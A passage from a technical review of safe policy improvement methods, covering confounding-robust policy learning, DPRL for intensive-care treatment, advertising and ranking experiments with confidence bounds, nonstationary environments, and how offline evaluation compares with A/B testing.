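Kallus and Zhou's method assumes a limit on the strength of unmeasured confounding, then searches for the policy with the best worst-case improvement over existing care. The user sets this limit by choosing a number Γ of at least 1. For any patient, the true odds of treatment (the probability of getting a treatment divided by the probability of not getting it) may differ from the odds estimated from the record by at most a factor of Γ. Setting Γ = 1 assumes that there is no unmeasured confounding.

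If w is the importance weight for existing records, one divided by the estimated probability of the treatment received, the true weight must then lie between

1 + (w − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(w − 1)

Suppose that 100 patients got a treatment and 80 survived, while 100 similar patients went untreated and 70 survived. Each estimated weight is 2. With Γ = 1.5, each true weight is between 1.67 and 2.5. In the worst case for the treatment, the treated patients who survived have a weight of 1.67 and those who died 2.5, which lowers the survival rate from 80% to 73%. The weights are reversed for the untreated patients, which raises their rate from 70% to 78%. The treatment might therefore be harmful, and if existing care is to treat nobody, the method makes no change. With Γ = 1.2, the worst-case rates are 77% and 74%, so the method would recommend the treatment. The decision changes at Γ = 1.31, and this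 threshold would be the same for a million patients with the same survival rates.

For larger problems, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It first finds the worst weights for the current policy, which only requires sorting the patients, choosing a cutoff, and giving those on one side their highest weight and the others their lowest. It then adjusts the policy to do better under those weights. If no policy improves on the baseline in the worst case, the algorithm returns the baseline.

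Kallus and Zhou prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than existing care by at most an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that every patient has some chance of receiving each treatment and that Γ is large enough to account for confounding. The probability δ accounts only for sampling error, and the user cannot verify from the data that Γ is large enough.

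When there is confounding, different baselines can lead to different policies, because the worst case depends on how the new policy differs from the baseline. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* notes that the policy with the highest value would otherwise also have the largest improvement over any baseline.

Kallus and Zhou trained hormone therapy policies on 48,458 women from the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women from the randomised trial. The outcome was blood pressure, from which they subtracted an artificial bonus for treated women to represent the therapy's other benefits. With a bonus of 0.93, policies from standard methods were worse than treating nobody, while the robust method found an improvement at some values of Γ. With a small bonus, the robust method avoided the harm that standard methods caused but found no improvement. With a large bonus, treating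 most women was best, and the robust method did worse than a standard method because it treated too few.

To choose Γ, they suggest leaving out each recorded variable in turn and measuring how much the estimated odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, the odds changed by factors between 0.8 and 1.2, except when the variable left out was a strong predictor such as age. A policy trained with Γ = 1.14 remained safe in the worst case for confounding up to 1.2. That bound is reasonable if no unrecorded variable influenced treatment as much as age did. In intensive care, a doctor's impression of the patient may well influence treatment that much. In the example of the useless drug, Γ would have to be at least 2.3.

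*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* develops more precise bounds of this kind and reports that its method outperforms Kallus and Zhou's in simulations with strong confounding. Kallus and Zhou's guarantee covers only single decisions, and extending the same limit to sepsis treatment would be difficult. With two equally likely treatments and Γ = 1.5, the largest possible weight for one decision is 1.5 times the smallest. Over 20 decisions, the largest could be about 3,300 times the smallest.

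### Changing treatment only at decision points

Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, address the unknown baseline in a different way. Their method, DPRL, recommends a treatment only where the record has enough evidence and otherwise leaves the decision to the clinician. It doesn't need to know what the clinician would do. The version for a finite number of states works as follows:

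1. For each state, average the returns recorded after visits to it. This estimates the value of the clinicians' policy from that state.
2. For each action in the state, average the returns that followed it.
3. Allow an action if it has at least N∧ observations and its average is at least as high as the state's average. A state with at least one allowed action is a decision point.
4. Build a model that contains only the decision points. Each transition goes from one decision point to the next one in a patient's record and includes the rewards and the time in between.
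5. Use policy iteration to find the best allowed action at each decision point. In every other state, the output is "DEFER".

Suppose clinicians treated patients in some state in three ways:

| Treatment | Observations | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 60 | 0.70 |
| Low dose | 55 | 0.80 |
| High dose | 4 | 0.95 |

The average over all 119 cases is 0.755. With N∧ = 50, the low dose is the only allowed action, so DPRL recommends it. The high dose has too few observations, and giving no drug has a below-average result. If only 30 patients had received the low dose, DPRL would defer.

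The method can use data from rarely visited states without deciding what to do in them. A treatment's average result may be known accurately even if the treatment leads to hundreds of different conditions, each rare. Sharma and colleagues built a small problem of this kind, in which the best action leads to many rarely visited states with good outcomes. A pessimistic method that penalised rare states did poorly there even with fairly large datasets.

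**The guarantee.** With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the clinicians' policy by at most

(V_max / (1 − γ)) × √( ln(C/δ) / N∧ )

where C is the number of state-action pairs with at least N∧ observations. Each allowed action looks at least as good as the clinicians' average in that state, so it can be worse only by the estimation error. Deferring changes nothing and adds no error. Strictly, the proof should allow for every pair that could have reached the threshold and not only those that did, but C is inside a logarithm, so this makes little difference.

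This bound is much tighter than SPIBB's. In the earlier 25-state example, it requires about 300,000 observations per pair even if all 100 pairs count, compared with SPIBB's 33 million. It still guarantees nothing at practical thresholds, because with N∧ = 50 it allows a loss of about 7.8 in a problem where no policy is worth more than 1.

For continuous measurements such as blood pressure, a second version of DPRL averages over recorded states within a distance r of the current one. Its bound has an extra term for the differences between neighbouring states. This version assumes that clinicians make all later decisions when it compares actions, so it doesn't plan several changes together.

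In a simulated 10×10 grid, the data came from a "careless expert" who usually chose the worst action in a few states and acted optimally in the rest. Over 500 datasets, DPRL did better than the competing methods in the worst 5% of cases and about as well on average. SPIBB's worst cases got worse when it had to use an estimated baseline. This setup suits DPRL because the expert's mistakes are few, systematic and easy to correct. DPRL also learned good policies in five Atari video games from 100,000 recorded steps each, after Sharma and colleagues had tuned the settings for each game.

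### The test on hospital records

Sharma and colleagues then applied the continuous version to intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, whom doctors treat with the same fluids and vasopressors as sepsis patients. They used 500 patients for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for final evaluation. The state had 29 features, including blood pressure, urine output and recent doses, with weights based on earlier work with medical experts. The 16 actions combined four levels of fluids with four levels of vasopressors.

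With N∧ = 50 and r = 10, DPRL deferred to the clinicians more than 95% of the time. Its policy had a higher estimated value than the clinicians', while the policies from SPIBB and two pessimistic methods did not. A policy with few changes is also practical, because a physician can review each change.

Deferring to clinicians also increases the effective sample size. These patients had about 58 recorded decisions each, so DPRL would change fewer than three per patient on average. If clinicians already chose the recommended action half the time, about one patient in eight, or 125 of the 1,000 in the evaluation, would match DPRL's policy at three such decisions, while almost none would match a policy that prescribed all 58.

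The result is still only an estimate from records, made using a doubly robust method with an estimated behaviour policy. Sharma and colleagues expect both the estimated policy and the predicted values to be inaccurate for some kinds of patients. The threshold of 50 may also overstate the evidence. In practice the method includes every similar moment from a patient, although the theorem is based on counting each patient once, so many of the 50 observations could come from a few patients.

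DPRL also doesn't protect against unmeasured confounding. It compares patients who received a treatment with all patients in similar recorded states, and unrecorded differences in severity distort this comparison. If doctors tend to give vasopressors to patients who look worse than their measurements suggest, withholding the drug will seem better than it is, and with enough such cases DPRL would recommend withholding it.

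None of these studies reports using a method with a formal improvement guarantee to treat patients. Thomas and colleagues used a simulator, Kallus and Zhou reanalysed completed studies, and Sharma and colleagues evaluated their policy on past records. Sharma and colleagues suggest further evaluation in a "silent trial", in which the system makes recommendations that clinicians don't see. This would show how often clinicians already do what the system recommends, but not what happens when a recommendation changes what they do. A randomised trial could measure that without hidden confounding. With DPRL, the trial would need to randomise treatment only at the few decision points where the policy recommends a change.

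## Use in advertising, recommendation and ranking

A website's software chooses each advertisement or search result, so it can record the exact probability of every choice and all the information used to make it. Analysts can then compute importance weights without estimating those probabilities, and unmeasured confounding, a major problem in hospital records, largely disappears. A big site also collects millions of records, many of which involve a single decision with an immediate result, such as a click.

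Other features of these applications make improvements harder to guarantee. There are about 9 billion ways to fill five places in order from 100 documents, so a search engine has rarely shown the exact ranking that a new policy would choose. Users' interests also change, and the gains from a better policy are usually small. If a new policy raises the share of visits that lead to a click from 0.5% to 0.505%, an ordinary test at δ = 0.05 needs about 25 million visits under each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

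### Advertising for a Fortune 20 company

Thomas and colleagues tested High Confidence Policy Improvement on an advertising problem built from the records of one of the 20 largest US companies by revenue. Thomas describes the set-up in his thesis, which reports separate runs. Adobe fitted a simulator to real visits to the company's website. The simulator represents each visitor as 10 numbers that summarise what the company knows about them. At each visit, the policy shows an advertisement from one of two classes, the visitor clicks or doesn't, and the 10 numbers change. A trajectory ends after 10 visits, because few real visitors came back more often.

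When the policy shows each class half the time, visitors click on only 0.27% of visits, so about 97% of trajectories contain no click.

In the 2015 paper, the algorithm ran repeatedly on a growing dataset, with δ = 0.05. The exact truncated bound needed the most trajectories, the t-test fewer, and the BCa bootstrap the fewest. The marketing results appear only as curves ending at 3,000 trajectories, a range chosen so that even the exact bound would have enough data. Across the paper's three test problems, BCa found an improvement with as few as 50 trajectories.

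The exact bound needed far fewer trajectories here than in Adobe's earlier simulator, probably because there was more room for improvement, as in mountain car. The scale for the average return runs from 0.06 to 0.2, so the best policies may have had two or three times the average return of the initial one.

No bad policy passed the test in the marketing problem, but each version of the algorithm had only ten runs. A version that accepted a bad policy in 5% of runs would still have a 60% chance of accepting none in ten runs.

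Thomas's thesis also shows how an analyst might present such evidence to a company. The recorded data came from 100,000 simulated visitors, 90% of them under the current policy and 10% under a policy that chose between the two classes at random. For a new policy, he plotted the exact lower bound on the click rate at every confidence level, next to the current policy's observed rate of 0.432%. A manager can read from the plot how confident the company can be of any given gain, though the confidence level applies to each bound separately, not to all of them together. A weighted estimate put the new policy's click rate at 0.484%. Its true rate, measured on 2 million simulated visitors, was 0.496%, so the estimate erred towards the click rates of the policies that produced the data, as weighted estimates tend to. At the time of the thesis, Adobe's researchers were using these plots to evaluate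 new policies and working to pass the technology to a product team.

### Clicks per visit and clicks per visitor

Most advertising systems treat every visit as if it came from a new person and maximize clicks per visit. Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*, argue for counting clicks per visitor, which they call lifetime value. In their example, one policy gets a click from half its visitors, none of whom return, so it averages 0.5 clicks both per visit and per visitor. Under another policy, four people make 17 visits and click six times, which is 0.35 clicks per visit but 1.5 per visitor. A car maker might get results like the second policy's by showing financing and service offers before it offers a discount.

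The researchers used records from two banks. One had 7 offers and about 200,000 interactions, and the other had 12 offers and 4 million interactions. Each bank had assigned some visitors to receive random offers for the whole campaign, which gave 20,000 and 250,000 interactions, respectively, where the probability of showing each offer was known. The researchers trained their policies on data from the other visitors and kept the random-offer data for evaluation.

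The short-term policy predicts which offer a visitor is most likely to click now. The long-term policy comes from fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly re-estimates each offer's value, counting later clicks. Because this method does not improve steadily from round to round, the researchers computed a lower bound on the policy's value after each round, using one set of random visitors, and kept the policy with the highest bound. They computed the final bound on a separate set so that this selection did not inflate it.

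Both policies show their preferred offer 90% of the time and another offer otherwise. With seven offers, a visitor who happened to see the preferred offer has a weight of 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, and three such visits give a weight of about 250. This makes long histories hard to use, but only about 5% of visits came from returning visitors.

On both datasets, the short-term policy had the higher lower bounds on clicks per visit and the long-term policy had the higher lower bounds on clicks per visitor, as intended. However, a higher lower bound does not establish that a policy is better, since the other policy's bound may be looser. A bound on the difference between the two policies' performance would have settled the question. Theocharous and colleagues evaluated the policies only on past records.

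### Learning to rank from biased clicks

People are more likely to click on what they see first. In the standard model of this position bias, the probability of a click on a document is the probability that the user examines its position, multiplied by the probability that the document is relevant. Weighting each click corrects for the bias. The weight is the document's exposure (how likely users are to examine it) under the new ranking, divided by its exposure under the old one. These weights are far smaller than weights for whole rankings, but they can still be large. If users always examine the first position and examine the fifth 4% of the time, a click on the fifth document gets a weight of 25 when a new policy moves that document to the top.

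With little data, a few such clicks can therefore reorder the results. Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023), in *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization*, add a penalty for departing from the old ranking's exposure. Let h₀(d) be document d's share of the total exposure under the old ranking and h(d) its share under the new one. The divergence between the two rankings is

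D = Σ h(d)² / h₀(d)

averaged over queries. For a given new policy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

value ≥ estimate − √( (Z / N) × ((1 − δ) / δ) × D )

where the value is the expected number of clicks, N is the number of recorded interactions, and Z is the number of documents a user examines on average. The method looks for the policy with the highest lower bound.

In the experiments, users examine position k with probability 1/k², down to the fifth position. D is 1 for an unchanged ranking, 1.01 after swapping the last two documents, and 17.4 after swapping the first and the last. At δ = 0.05 and N = 400, the subtracted term is 0.26 for an unchanged ranking and 1.10 for the large swap. For comparison, no ranking can earn more than 1.46 clicks on average. With 40,000 interactions, both values of the subtracted term are ten times smaller. The method therefore stays close to the old ranking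 at first and can move further from it as data accumulate.

The researchers simulated clicks on three public datasets in which people had judged the relevance of documents. The table gives the quality of the top five results, where 1 is the ideal order:

| Dataset | Old ranking | No penalty, 400 interactions | Penalty, 400 interactions | No penalty, 1 billion | Penalty, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
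| Yahoo | 0.677 | 0.659 | 0.677 | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| MSLR | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.434 | 0.481 | 0.480 |
| Istella | 0.635 | 0.576 | 0.635 | 0.706 | 0.706 |

The new ranking matched the old one after about 125, 350 and 400 interactions with the penalty, compared with about 1,100, 10,000 and 11,000 without it. The penalty did not visibly reduce long-run performance. Even the penalized method did worse than the old ranking at the start, because it had to estimate the old policy's exposure from the data. A company that knows its own ranking policy could probably avoid this early drop.

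The results are better evidence for the penalty than for the guarantee. Like Hi-CoLA, the method searches for the highest bound without a held-out test, so the theorem does not cover the policy it finds. At δ = 0.1, the method performed almost exactly like the version with no penalty, and both did well below the old ranking when data were scarce. Good protection against this required a much smaller δ, and the researchers found no disadvantage even at δ = 0.00001. In practice, δ therefore sets the strength of the penalty.

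### A limit on change that needs no click model

Users also tend to trust whatever a search engine puts first. In *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2024) use a model in which people click on an irrelevant document in first position 65% of the time and a fully relevant one in fifth position 60% of the time. Their first new method corrects for this trust bias and combines the penalty with a doubly robust estimate. Its bound holds only if users behave as the model assumes and the model's parameters are correct.

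Proximal ranking policy optimization (PRPO) directly limits how much a new ranking can differ from the old one. Each document has a weight that depends on its position, and the method computes the ratio of its new weight to its old weight. Moving a document up or down improves the training score only until this ratio reaches a limit. With a common position weight and a limit of 1.15, moving a document from fourth place to first or second improves the score no more than moving it to third, however many clicks the document received.

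Whatever loss a company is willing to accept, the limits can be set so that the ranking with the best score loses no more than that. This theorem does not require a click model, but it is fairly weak, because a limit of 1 removes any reason to change the ranking, and the theorem does not give the probability of an improvement. Tighter limits prevent gains as well as losses.

When simulated users followed the assumed model, both methods matched the old ranking within about 500 queries. The ranking produced by the doubly robust estimate without protection was still much worse than the old one with fewer than 100,000 queries. The penalized method used δ = 0.95 in this comparison, so its formal bound would hold with a probability of only 5%.

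The researchers then reversed the clicks, so that simulated users mostly clicked on irrelevant documents. The penalized method got worse as data accumulated, even at δ = 0.01, because its penalty shrinks as N grows and the misleading clicks then dominate training. With fixed limits, PRPO's largest losses were about 12%, 10% and 20% on the three datasets.

However, no single setting achieved both results. In the first experiment, PRPO's limits widened in proportion to the number of queries, which let it reach the best performance. After 1,000 queries, a document's weight could grow tenfold. In the test with reversed clicks, the limits stayed fixed. A company that widens the limits as it collects data is again relying on its clicks being informative.

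### When users change

Suppose an advertising policy's click rate falls steadily from 6% to 4% over ten months, and the record contains a million visits spread evenly over that time. The average click rate is 5%, with a 95% lower bound of about 4.96%, but next month's rate will be below 4% if the decline continues. A larger record from the same ten months would only move the bound closer to 5%.

If the click rates of the new policy and the baseline fall in the same way, comparing the two on the same visits can still give the right decision. The comparison fails when the difference between their click rates changes. For example, a policy that favours winter coats may look better than the baseline in December and be worse in May. Thomas and colleagues note that companies commonly retrain their advertising policies every day to keep up with such changes.

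In *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems*, Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues found that orders per visit to a company's website rose substantially over three years. They propose forecasting a policy's performance by computing an importance-weighted estimate for each past period, fitting a time-series model to these estimates, and predicting the next one. On the site with the strongest trend, the typical prediction error was 0.0033 orders per visit, compared with 0.0068 when averaging all past estimates. The error fell by about 14% on a site with a mild trend and hardly changed on a third with little trend. The forecasts have no confidence bound.

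*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) uses a safety condition that compares the new and current policies at a chosen future time. Like High Confidence Policy Improvement, its algorithm uses separate data to search for a policy and to test it, but it fits a curve to each policy's past importance-weighted returns and extends the curve to forecast the return at that future time. It then bounds the two policies' forecasts separately, which is less precise than bounding their difference. The guarantee is approximate because the bounds rely on the statistical bootstrap, in a form that allows the amount of noise to vary over time.

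The forecast needs an assumption about how a policy's value changes over time, because even a slowly changing environment can change that value substantially. With γ = 0.95 and rewards of at most 1, no policy is worth more than 20, but a total shift of 0.01 in each action's next-state probabilities could change a policy's value by up to 3.8 from one trajectory to the next. Chandak and colleagues therefore assume that the value follows a smooth curve of a known form. A news story that suddenly changes opinion of a product would violate this assumption. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) proposes an estimate of future value that allows for both gradual and abrupt changes.

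The 2020 method also assumes that the company's own past decisions did not cause the trend. The assumption fails if visitors tire of an advertisement they have seen too often. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, Chandak, Shankar and colleagues study how to evaluate a policy when the system's own actions, outside events or both change the environment.

### Offline bounds and A/B tests

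Unlike most hospitals, a website can easily run an A/B test, which measures the new policy on current users without importance weights or a click model. In Thomas's advertising problem, detecting the rise from 0.432% to 0.496% with 80% probability would take about 140,000 visits under each policy, or 14,000 visitors with ten visits each. The offline evaluation used 100,000 visitors. But the A/B test shows half its visitors an untried policy that may be worse than the current one.

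Offline evaluation can also reduce performance, because it needs data collected with some randomness. Showing random advertisements to 10% of visitors, as in Thomas's example, would lose about 4% of all clicks.

A company can use the same random record to evaluate many policies. If a new policy deterministically chooses one of 12 offers at each visit, a randomly chosen offer matches its choice one time in 12. The second bank's 250,000 random interactions would therefore estimate the click rate of any such policy about as precisely as an A/B test with 21,000 visits under that policy. Testing 100 policies online at that precision would take 2.1 million visits. Offline, the same 250,000 interactions are enough for all 100, although the bounds need a correction for the number of policies. When the policies are similar, a correction like the one in CSPI-MT loosens the bounds less than dividing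 δ by 100 does.

Offline bounds can help a company decide which policies are worth testing in an A/B test. If the upper end of the confidence interval for a policy's improvement is below zero, the company can drop the policy. If the interval includes zero, a test is worthwhile when the possible gain justifies its cost. If the whole interval is above zero, a short test can check for what the bound does not cover, such as recent changes in users' behaviour.

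*Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) uses data from old A/B tests to decide whether to replace a fixed split between options with a policy that adapts to each user. It compares a fixed list of policies offline and in simulation. Adaptive policies did better when users differed in which option suited them, and offered little benefit otherwise. The paper leaves large live experiments to later work.

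Off-policy estimation can also shorten the A/B test. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) and *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (2026) both use the overlap between the two policies. In the earlier example of a website with two advertisements, the policies agreed for 90% of visitors. An A/B test that excludes those visitors from the comparison needs about one seventh as many people as an ordinary test.

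Jeunen and Ustimenko's short-video platform combined the two approaches, using lower bounds to train new policies and A/B tests to confirm the gains.
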